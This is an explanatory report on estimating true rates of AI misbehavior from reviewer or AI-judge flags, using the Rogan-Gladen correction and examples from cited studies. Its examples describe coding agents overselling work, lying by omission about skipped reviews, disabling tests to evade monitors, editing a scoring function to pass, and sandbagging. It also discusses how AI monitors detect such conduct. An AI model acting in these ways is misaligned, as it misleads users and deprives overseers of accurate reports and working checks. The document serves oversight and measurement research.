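# Correcting measured rates of AI misbehavior for reviewer error

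## What reviewers count and how they can be wrong

The misbehavior rate of an AI system is the share of its conversations or agent sessions in which it misbehaves in a specified way, such as telling a user that the tests passed when it never ran them. Developers and outside researchers can only estimate this rate. They draw a sample of transcripts, each the record of one conversation or session, and a reviewer reads each transcript and flags it if they judge that the misbehavior occurred. The published rate is usually the number of flagged transcripts divided by the number reviewed.

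The measured rate is the share of transcripts that reviewers flag, which may be quite different from the share that contains misbehavior. Reviewers miss real cases, which lowers the measured rate, and flag transcripts in which nothing went wrong, which raises it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and when misbehavior is rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber real cases. Someone who knows how often a reviewer makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true share from the flagged share. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty comes from measuring the reviewer's error rates and from how much the estimate changes when those rates are slightly off.

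### Who does the counting

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that a developer can sample its own production data to see how often different failures occur, while outside evaluators generally cannot, because user conversations are private. Outsiders rely instead on conversations that users have agreed to make public. Sheahan and Carroll, both OpenAI researchers, studied one such collection, WildChat, which holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared them in return for free access to the ChatGPT models available at the time.

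Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a developer's count in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they report 259 cases of "misrepresenting work completion" per 100,000 assistant turns, or about 0.26%. A turn is a single reply, so this is not a rate per conversation. They also say that their rates come from fixed measurement procedures that were "validated but may be imperfect", a caveat that is easily lost when the number is quoted elsewhere.

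In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the outside research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from its own work. The group looked for two behaviors. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better verified than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work, such as by switching off an automatic test, without the user's permission. Transluce reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990. In its own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. A misbehavior rate is therefore specific to the set of sessions it was measured on, and a few users can change it substantially. For example, one person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion.

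In both studies a language model did the labeling, and an obvious reason is the time human review takes. The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits AI agents doing industrial tasks, spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript. At that pace, one person would need about 1,300 to 2,000 hours to review 10,000 transcripts, which is most or all of a working year. Some transcripts take far longer. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a thorough human review of a single transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. Its researchers gave their sample of 10,000 transcripts to two AI annotators.

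In this report, "reviewer" means a person, and an "AI judge" is a language model that labels transcripts using a written rubric. Both make the same two kinds of mistake, and the arithmetic that follows applies to both.

### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 transcripts and 20 of them contain a false claim of success. The example is invented, though its true rate of 0.2% is close to the 0.26% that OpenAI measured for misrepresented work. Suppose also that a good reviewer flags 80% of the transcripts with misbehavior and passes 99% of the clean ones. On average, the verdicts would be as follows.

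| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains misbehavior | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 116 | about 9,884 | 10,000 |

All the basic terms are defined using these cells. Epidemiologists coined or standardized most of them for disease tests, and they use "prevalence" for what this report calls the true rate.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
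|---|---|---|
| True rate, or prevalence (π) | Share of transcripts that really contain the misbehavior | 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% |
| Observed rate (p) | Share of transcripts that the reviewer flagged | 116 / 10,000 = 1.16% |
| Sensitivity (Se) | Probability that the reviewer flags a transcript with misbehavior | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Specificity (Sp) | Probability that the reviewer does not flag a clean transcript | 9,880 / 9,980 = 99% |
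| False-positive rate (1 − Sp) | Probability that the reviewer flags a clean transcript | 100 / 9,980 = 1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged transcripts that really contain the misbehavior | 16 / 116 = 14% |

The observed rate is nearly six times the true rate, and this with a reviewer who gets 99 clean transcripts out of 100 right.

Specificity is easy to confuse with positive predictive value. Specificity describes the clean row and is the share of clean transcripts that the reviewer passed. Positive predictive value describes the flagged column and is the share of flagged transcripts that actually contain misbehavior. HealthKnowledge, an online public health textbook, defines it for medical screening as the probability of having the disease given a positive result. A reader who hears "99% specificity" may conclude that 99% of the flags are right, but in the example only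 14% are.

Computer scientists call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall", and AI papers often report precision without a usable figure for recall. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract episodes of misalignment from 20,574 real coding sessions. Two experts then checked 200 of the episodes that survived a second filtering pass and put the precision at 0.93, which means that about 93% of the reported episodes are genuine. Precision doesn't measure how many episodes the model missed, so the experts also rated coverage in 30 sessions on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average of 1.77. That score is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a sensitivity, because a rating of "partially complete" does not give the number of missed episodes.

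Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The reviewer in the example is right about 98.96% of the time, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right 99.8% of the time despite having a sensitivity of zero.

The developer sees only the bottom row of the first table, which shows 116 flags and 9,884 passes. The developer doesn't know that 16 of the flags are real cases and 100 are false alarms, or that there are 4 misses among the passed transcripts, which nobody plans to review again.

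### Why a human verdict is not the truth

People are often better placed than an AI judge to decide which transcripts are real cases, but they also make both kinds of error, counting some transcripts that aren't real cases and missing some that are.

When a coding agent edits a failing test and the test then passes, the edit looks like cheating, but it may be an honest repair. Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion counts deleting the assertion that failed, but not adding a missing required field to the test's sample data. In the second case the test itself was broken, and after the repair it can still catch the faults it is meant to catch. A reviewer who skims will flag both edits, and the flag on the repair is a false positive. AI judges make similar mistakes. *Beyond Final Answers* describes tool failures that were labeled "factual hallucination" although the agent had only reported the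 error.

The problems reviewers miss tend to involve something the agent did not do. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent says a proposed code change is ready to merge, although it never launched the review agents its instructions required. No single line of the transcript looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know that the review was mandatory and check the whole session to establish that it never happened. Transluce found such "lying by omission" harder to detect than active misbehavior, and left laziness out of its study for similar reasons.

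Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information to judge the agent's conduct. When Tang and colleagues inspected 100 of the records their model had extracted, before any filtering, they found two recurring sources of false positives. The model flagged behavior that fell short of its own standard of good conduct when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, and it attributed faults to the agent based on things that were not in the log, such as project files it had not been given. A second automated pass then discarded almost half of the 29,896 extracted episodes, though some of those may have been genuine, since that pass also used a language model. A careful human reviewer would probably make the first mistake less often, but would not have the missing files either.

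In other cases, the right answer is unclear. Transluce describes an agent that fixed a missing link in a website's sidebar, confirmed that the new version had gone live, and listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce counts this as overselling but also labels it a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgments of the transcript would split about evenly. The true rate therefore depends on how the misbehavior is defined. If the definition changes to allow inferences like this one, the number of real cases falls even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

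For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behavior in software work, two researchers independently labeled 100 responses by the same criteria. They agreed on 92% of the 50 responses from one type of scenario and 90% of the 50 from the other, leaving nine disagreements. In each of the nine, at least one researcher was wrong by those criteria. The scenarios were meant to bring out deception, so hard cases presumably made up a much larger share than in ordinary use, where most transcripts plainly contain no misbehavior. Still, disagreement anywhere near that level would obscure a true misbehavior rate of 0.2%.

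How often reviewers agree also depends on what they are asked. The two experts working with Tang and colleagues differed on only 6 of 200 records when they judged whether an episode was genuine. When they classified a separate sample of 100 episodes by form, cause, damage and resolution, they agreed on 78% of labels overall and on just 65% for the cause. A misbehavior rate depends on the easier judgment, whether misbehavior occurred at all. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for example if they both overlook the same missing review.

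### A better label to measure against

To measure a reviewer's sensitivity or specificity, someone has to compare the reviewer's verdicts with more trustworthy labels, called reference labels. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, a third researcher settled disagreements, while Tang and colleagues had their experts discuss them. Spending more time on each transcript and having access to files missing from the log also make reference labels more reliable.

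The reference labels used to check a reviewer can also be weak. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that an AI judge classified 12.58% of 2,583 emails between AI agents as misaligned. In a check on 50 emails, the judge agreed with one author's labels 92% of the time. The same author had written the codebook, the document that defines the categories. The paper acknowledges that this agreement reflects consistency with the codebook and is not an independent gold standard. The judge may be faithfully applying one person's reading of the categories, and if it misses something that person also tends to overlook, the check will not show an error.

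Epidemiologists faced the same problem with disease tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and set out the standard correction. We can apply their method to AI transcripts by treating misbehavior as the disease and the reviewer as the test.

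Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* how much the adjustment can matter. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Adjusting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The reference labels came from a laboratory assay, but it had identified only 32 people in the validation data as free of HIV, few for estimating specificity. Edwards and colleagues think the largest barrier to using the correction is probably the lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity. No laboratory assay can detect a misleading summary of a coding session, so the reference label has to come from another, more careful reading.

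## Why false positives can outnumber real cases

Most of the flags in the running example are false because far more transcripts are free of misbehavior than contain it. The reviewer flags 80% of the 20 transcripts that contain misbehavior, which gives 16 real flags, and 1% of the other 9,980, which gives about 100 false ones.

### The observed rate has a floor

Flags come from two places. A share π of the transcripts contains misbehavior, and the reviewer flags a fraction Se of those, which contributes Se × π to the observed rate. The remaining share, 1 − π, is clean, and the reviewer wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of it. Adding the two contributions gives the observed rate:

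p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) gives the same equation for disease tests. In the running example, the equation gives 0.80 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.01158, or 1.16%.

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain π makes the formula easier to read:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

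The observed rate plotted against the true rate is a straight line. It starts at 1 − Sp, the false-positive rate, so this reviewer would flag 1% of transcripts even if none contained misbehavior. The slope is Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.79, so each one-percentage-point rise in the true rate raises the observed rate by 0.79 points. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags clean transcripts as often as bad ones, in which case the observed rate stays the same whatever the true rate is.

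The next table applies the formula to the same reviewer at four true rates.

| True rate | Real flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Observed rate | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 4.95% | 19% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.79% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 16 | about 100 | 1.16% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | about 100 | 1.01% | 99% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the transcripts are clean in every row, while the number of real flags falls. Between the first row and the last, the true rate drops by a factor of 500, but the observed rate drops by a factor of only about five.

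At a true rate of 5%, the observed rate is nearly right, but only by coincidence. The reviewer misses 100 real cases and raises 95 false alarms, so the two errors almost cancel. They cancel exactly when the true rate is about 4.8%. This reviewer's count is too low above that rate and too high below it. A developer who checked the reviewer on traffic with a 5% true rate and found the total about right would learn very little about how accurate its count would be at 0.2%.

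### When most flags are false

Real and false flags are equally common when Se × π equals (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). Solving for π gives the break-even rate:

π = (1 − Sp) / (1 − Sp + Se)

For the reviewer in the example, this is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. When the true rate is lower than that, most flags are false.

The formula also shows that when misbehavior is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity, and that specificity has to be extremely high for most flags to be correct. If the reviewer's sensitivity rose from 80% to 100%, the break-even rate would fall only from 1.2% to 1.0%, and at a true rate of 0.2% about 83% of the flags would still be false. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1% instead, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.12%. At the same true rate, the 10,000 transcripts would then yield 16 real flags and 10 false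 ones.

Lewis and Torgerson analyze a farm in the north east of England, where cattle tuberculosis is rare. The farm tested 118 cattle with a skin test, and one tested positive. From this result and the skin test's error rates, they estimate that about 0.96% of the herd was infected. In such areas, government policy requires a blood test of the whole herd after a confirmed case. The blood test has a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%, so at a true rate of 0.96%, only about 20% of the animals that test positive have the disease. Among the remaining 117 cattle, that means roughly one true positive and four false ones. They suggest that this may be one reason why so many cattle from these districts with a positive blood test show no infection when vets examine them after slaughter.

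### Trends shrink as well

A developer may not care much about the exact rate and only want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. If the error is constant, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the floor. But most people compare rates as ratios or percentage changes, and the floor distorts those badly.

Suppose the new model halves the true rate, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The observed rate falls from 1.16% to 1.08%, so a 50% improvement looks like an improvement of about 7%. Reviewer error also shrinks the apparent difference between systems. If one system misbehaves in 0.2% of transcripts and another in 2%, the reviewer will flag 1.16% and 2.58%, and a tenfold difference will look slightly more than twofold.

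In samples of 10,000 transcripts, halving the true rate removes about 8 flags, from 116 to 108. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 15 flags in either direction, so the developer would probably not notice the drop. Each sample would need roughly 140,000 transcripts for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

Even that assumes the reviewer's error rates stay exactly the same, which is a strong assumption. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1% between the two measurements, perhaps because someone tightened the rubric or because the new model writes in a style that looks more suspicious, the observed rate for the better model would be 1.18%. The developer would report a slight increase in misbehavior even though it had fallen by half. A larger sample doesn't help, because the error comes from the change in the false-positive rate.

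### The argument over defensive gun use

Survey researchers argued over the same arithmetic in the 1990s. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and estimated in 1995 that about 1.3% of adults used a gun in self-defense against another person in a typical year. That implied millions of defensive gun uses nationwide. The public health researcher David Hemenway replied in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997) that the survey had an "enormous problem of false positives", meaning people who reported a defensive gun use that had not happened.

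*Defensive Gun Uses*, which reports on another national telephone survey, cites competing estimates ranging from 108,000 uses a year, based on the government's National Crime Victimization Survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. If 2.5 million corresponds to about 1.3% of adults, then 108,000 corresponds to roughly 0.06%.

In a sample of 5,000, a rate of 1.3% means about 65 people say yes. If the true rate is 0.06%, only about 3 of them are telling the truth. The other 62 gave false answers, whether they misremembered the date, misunderstood the question or made up a story. So a false-positive rate of just over 1.2%, or about one person in 80, is enough for a survey to produce an estimate of 2.5 million when the true number is 108,000.

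When the event is this rare, people who hide a real gun use can't balance out the false reports. If all three real users in the sample kept quiet, the survey would lose three true reports and still have 62 false ones. The abstract of *Defensive Gun Uses* also states that a small proportion of false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every true user conceals the use.

Kleck and Gertz (1997) answered that Hemenway had reached his conclusion without "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence". They were right that this kind of arithmetic can't establish that 62 people gave false answers; it shows only that 62 false answers would be enough to produce the 1.3% estimate. That is still a serious problem for the estimate, because anyone who takes it at face value needs a reason to believe that the false-positive rate was far below 1%, and the number of yes answers doesn't provide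 one.

Asking more people does not settle the matter either. Marginal Revolution's *Defensive Gun Use and the Difficult Statistics of Rare Events* (2018) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked about defensive gun use in its own surveys in 1996, 1997 and 1998. More respondents reduce the sampling error, but if the same share of people answers falsely each time, every survey will be wrong by the same amount. To find out who is right, someone has to check the individual answers. A survey taker can rarely do that, but a developer who doubts a flag can reread the transcript.

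### What a low observed rate rules out

It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that every low misbehavior rate is mostly false alarms produced by a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate. The formula also works in the other direction. The observed rate is the sum of the real flags and the false flags, and the real flags can't be fewer than zero. The false flags alone therefore can't exceed the observed rate:

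(1 − Sp) × (1 − π) ≤ p

Dividing by 1 − π gives a ceiling on the false-positive rate:

1 − Sp ≤ p / (1 − π)

When misbehavior is rare, 1 − π is close to one, so the ceiling on the false-positive rate is barely above the observed rate. Suppose a developer reports 10 flags per 100,000 transcripts, or 0.01%, and the true rate is no higher than 1%. Then the reviewer wrongly flags at most 0.0101% of the clean transcripts. A reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 1,000 false alarms on the same transcripts. Such a reviewer could have raised only 10 flags if at least 99% of the transcripts contained misbehavior and it missed practically all of it.

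So a 1% false-positive rate is a problem for observed rates near 1% or above, such as the 1.3% in the gun survey. Objecting to an observed rate of 0.01% because "even good reviewers are wrong 1% of the time" is an arithmetical error, since reviewers who wrongly flagged 1% of clean cases would have produced a much higher rate. The same applies to the 0.26% of turns that OpenAI reported for misrepresented work.

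The ceiling assumes that the sample is large enough for the observed rate to be close to the long-run rate. Ten flags in 100,000 transcripts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run rate of up to about 18 per 100,000, so the ceiling is about 0.018% rather than 0.01%, which is still far below 1%. The argument is weaker for small samples. A reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate has about a 13% chance of flagging none of 200 clean transcripts, so a developer who saw no flags in such a sample could not rule out that rate.

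The ceiling also holds only for the traffic on which the developer measured the observed rate, so it no longer applies if the developer uses the reviewer on a different product. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population it is used on. A reviewer may make one mistake in 10,000 on everyday requests, most of which offer no opportunity for the misbehavior, but one in 20 on long coding sessions full of edited tests.

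A low false-positive rate also doesn't mean that the flags are right. With 10 flags per 100,000, all 10 could be false, and the true rate might be zero. The developer has learned that false alarms inflate the measured rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is small but could be the entire measured rate.

The ceiling does not rule out missed cases. A reviewer who catches only one real case in ten and never raises a false alarm would also report 10 flags per 100,000 if the true number were 100. Inferring a low true rate from a low observed rate requires some knowledge of the reviewer's sensitivity, which a count of flags does not provide.

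### AI auditors and the 5% false-positive rate

AI judges can read far more transcripts than people can, and the number of false alarms grows with the number of transcripts. The main public data on how often AI judges are wrong about agent misbehavior come from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained some behavior of interest. The two behaviors that matter most here are reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the task or getting around its rules, and sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose.

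METR then had several language models judge the reviewed transcripts. Such a judge can give each transcript a suspicion score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold for flagging a transcript. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more clean transcripts. METR compared the judges at the threshold where each one flagged 5% of the clean transcripts, and the best caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

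Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated these tests with two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and all the judges flagged this as reward hacking. But the more of the real problems Hall and Thompson tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to review.

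The number of false alarms per real catch depends on the true rate. According to a news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of the transcripts contained reward hacking. At the running example's true rate of 0.2%, the same judge would catch all or nearly all of the 20 real cases in 10,000 transcripts and raise about 500 false alarms, or about 25 for each real catch. False alarms would equal real catches at a true rate of about 4.9%, the judge's break-even rate.

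This problem does not appear in MALT itself, because about 62% of the reviewed transcripts contain a behavior of interest. Suppose a judge with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate labeled all 2,690 of them. It would flag about 1,425 transcripts correctly and 51 wrongly, so only about 3% of its flags would be false. At a true rate of 0.2%, about 97% of its flags would be false, even with the same error rates. METR warns that the share of positive labels in MALT does not meaningfully measure how common the behaviors are, because the transcripts came from searching for suspicious runs and from instructing models to misbehave. Precision measured on a collection like this is equally unsuitable for predicting precision in ordinary use.

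The 5% figure should not be applied to ordinary traffic either. METR's clean transcripts come from difficult tasks that give agents an incentive to cheat, and METR chose 5% as a point of comparison. If the same judge flagged only 0.5% of a company's everyday transcripts, its false-positive rate there could be at most slightly above 0.5%, whatever it was on MALT.

One remedy is to have people read what the judge flags. METR considers judges like these useful if there is capacity to review some false positives by hand. In the running example, a person would have to read about 520 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000. Human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* needed 8 to 12 minutes per transcript, so at that rate the reading would take roughly 70 to 100 hours. If the person had the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity of our usual reviewer, about 16 real cases and 5 false alarms would remain.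 This assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the judge's, which is optimistic. Both can mistake an honest repair to a broken test for misbehavior, so more than 5 false alarms would probably remain.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behavior, but are "extremely useful" for estimating how common it is on average. Even a judge whose flags can be wrong 25 times out of 26 can be used for this if its error rates are known, because a developer can subtract the floor from the observed rate and divide by the slope. Without that correction, the judge would be useless for measuring rare misbehavior, because at a true rate of 0.2% it would flag about 5.2% of the transcripts. The false-positive rate also has to be known very precisely. If it were 5.1% instead of 5%, the extra 0.1 percentage points would be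 half as large as the true rate.

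## The Rogan-Gladen estimator step by step

The observed rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, so a developer who knows the line can start from the observed rate and work back. The line is

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives the true rate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen estimator first subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate, which removes the flags that the reviewer would raise even if every transcript were clean. It then divides the result by Youden's J, which scales it up to account for the real cases that the reviewer missed.

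In the running example, the reviewer flagged 116 of 10,000 transcripts. With a 1% false-positive rate, 10,000 clean transcripts would produce 100 flags, which leaves 16. Dividing 16 by 0.79 gives 20.25 transcripts, or 0.2%. (The extra quarter of a transcript is a rounding error. The expected number of flags is 115.8, and 15.8 / 0.79 is exactly 20.)

The reviewer catches 80% of the real cases, but we divide by 0.79 because subtracting 100 flags removes slightly too many, as only 9,980 of the transcripts are clean. Each transcript with misbehavior replaces a clean one that would have had a 1% chance of a flag, so on average it adds 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 flags to the total.

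Machine learning researchers know the same formula as the "adjusted count". Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derived it for software that sorts documents, and wrote it in counts instead of rates:

real cases = (flags − false-positive rate × transcripts) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Forman wanted to answer questions where only the total matters, such as how many news articles each month are about terrorism. He compared the adjusted count with plain counting on 21 text-sorting tasks. When 20% of the test documents were positive, the adjusted count settled on 20% once the software had enough positive examples to learn from, though with only ten examples it came out too low. Plain counting never settled on the right answer, even with more training data.

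The formula corrects only the total. It doesn't show which flags are real or where the missed cases are.

### What the formula needs

The estimator needs a random sample of transcripts, error rates that hold for that sample, and a J that is not zero.

The sample has to be random because the formula corrects only for the reviewer's mistakes. If a developer picks out transcripts that mention failed tests, the formula estimates the true rate among those transcripts, which may be much higher than the rate in all traffic. Dropouts can also make a sample unrepresentative. In the East African HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the rapid test, and they were younger and more educated on average than the rest. Edwards and colleagues adjusted for this separately by giving more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused. This raised the corrected estimate only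 slightly, from 2.4% to 2.5%, but just 8% of the participants had refused.

The error rates must match the reviewer's error rates on the sample, but the validation set used to measure them can have a very different share of misbehavior. Sensitivity depends only on the bad transcripts and specificity only on the clean ones, so a developer can measure both on a set that is half misbehavior and use them where the true rate is 0.2%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider this the estimator's main advantage over rival methods, which can give wrong results when the two sets differ. Reusing the rates this way requires that the reviewer's chance of error depend only on whether the transcript is really bad, and not on, say, which model wrote it.

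That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge, Mistral Large, grade two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened this false gap to 33 points.

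Sensitivity also has to refer to the same unit as the observed rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check caught about one in five recurring faults, and they used that figure as its sensitivity for single verdicts. But a check has thirty chances to catch a fault that recurs in thirty conversations, so its sensitivity for any one conversation could be very different. They had not measured specificity, so they had to assume a value. For an observed rate of 10%, the formula gave a true rate of 50% with perfect specificity and 33% with 95% specificity. They acknowledge both problems and call the result an order-of-magnitude illustration, which seems about right.

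### A reviewer who does no better than chance

J is zero when the reviewer flags the same share of bad and clean transcripts. Suppose a reviewer flags 1% of each. They will flag about 100 out of 10,000 transcripts whether none, 20, or all of them contain misbehavior. The number of flags doesn't depend on the true rate, so we can't calculate the true rate from it, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

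The food-ordering check is a real example of this. In one batch of 100 test conversations it failed none, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. An AI judge also read the conversations and often noted problems, but the check did not use its notes. For quality problems, then, the check's sensitivity and false-positive rate were both zero.

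If a reviewer known to catch 80% of real cases flags none of 10,000 transcripts, the true rate is very probably below 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a check that flags nothing can never provide information about the true rate. The food-ordering check's result is worthless because the check would have flagged nothing whatever the agent did.

According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen argued in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that a procedure should be called a "test" only if it detects disease better than chance. This requires sensitivity to be greater than the false-positive rate, so that J is above zero. A positive result from such a test always makes disease more likely. The reviewer in the running example easily meets this standard, since a flag raises the probability of misbehavior from 0.2% to 14%.

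The formula works for more values of J than the definition allows. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires only that J is not zero, so it can be negative. Suppose our usual reviewer misreads the form, ticking "clean" for every transcript they mean to flag and flagging every one they mean to mark clean. Their sensitivity becomes 20%, their specificity 1% and their J −0.79, and they flag 9,884 transcripts. The formula gives (0.9884 + 0.01 − 1) / (−0.79), which is 0.2% again. Forman notes that reversing the verdicts and starting over would work equally well. A reviewer who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, but a reviewer whose J is close to zero is no use. For Gemma 3's biology answers, the 95% interval around the judge's J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so Fiedler could not rule out that the judge was guessing.

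### The correction can go either way

In the running example the correction lowers the rate, and with rare misbehavior it usually will. It raises the rate when the reviewer misses more real cases than they raise false alarms. Between the two there is a true rate at which the raw figure happens to be right. To find it, set the observed rate equal to the true rate:

π = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

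Collecting the terms that contain π gives

π = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the reviewer's two error rates. For our reviewer, that is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%.

Lee and colleagues rearrange the equation to show how far off the raw figure is at any other true rate:

observed rate − true rate = (2 − Se − Sp) × (cancellation point − true rate)

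Reviewer error always moves the raw figure from the true rate toward the cancellation point, and more errors move it further. At a true rate of 0.2%, our reviewer's raw figure is too high by 0.21 × (4.76 − 0.2), or about 0.96 percentage points. At a true rate of 20%, it is 3.2 points too low, so the developer would see 16.8%.

The cancellation point can lie almost anywhere. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an AI judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its errors cancel when 75% of the answers are correct. Challen, Chatzilena and colleagues (2024), in *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence*, put the cancellation point at a prevalence of 1.2% for a medical test with the same 80% sensitivity as our reviewer but a specificity of 99.75%.

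Improving a reviewer can make the raw rate less accurate. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *Single test error adjustment*, a guide to a software package for these corrections, gives the example of a disease that 10% of people have and a test with 80% sensitivity. With a specificity of 95%, about 12.5% of people test positive, which is too many. With 99.5%, about 8.5% do, which is too few. The raw rate is correct when specificity is about 97.8%, and raising specificity further makes it less accurate.

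Adjusting an AI judge's threshold until misses and false alarms balance is not a reliable substitute for the correction. Forman calls the idea "ill-conceived" because the threshold that balances them depends on the true rate, which the developer is trying to measure. A judge balanced for last month's traffic will be out of balance as soon as the true rate changes, and the uncorrected rate will change by less than the true rate does.

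### A quarter of agent skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a raw and a corrected figure. An agent skill is a package of instructions and code that an AI agent loads for a particular job. Liu and colleagues collected 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces and scanned them with an automated tool that combined fixed rules with a language model. The scanner flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, for at least one security flaw, often nothing worse than careless coding. The arithmetic is the same for skills as for transcripts.

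To measure the scanner's errors, two security researchers labeled 200 skills by hand, without seeing its verdicts. They judged 63 to be flawed and 137 to be sound. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63, a sensitivity of 82.5%, and passed 129 of the 137, a specificity of 94.2%. The correction is then

(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.203 / 0.767 = 26.5%

The correction moved the figure by only 0.4 percentage points because misses and false flags nearly cancelled out. With these error rates, they cancel when the true rate is 0.058 / 0.233, or about 25%, and the true rate happened to be close to that. The corrected figure implies that the scanner missed about 1,440 flawed skills and wrongly flagged about 1,330 sound ones, so about one flag in six was wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the small change mainly to the scanner's high specificity, though they add that misses slightly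 outweighed false flags.

The same scanner would give an unreliable estimate for a rare flaw. If only 1% of skills were flawed, it would flag about 6.6% of them, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would be false. The correction would bring the estimate back to 1% only if the specificity were exactly right, and that figure comes from just 137 skills, eight of which the scanner wrongly flagged. If it had wrongly flagged nine, the corrected estimate would fall from 1% to 0.05%, and if it had wrongly flagged seven, the estimate would rise to 1.9%. At the actual observed rate of 26.1%, the same changes move the corrected estimate up or down by only about 0.7 points.

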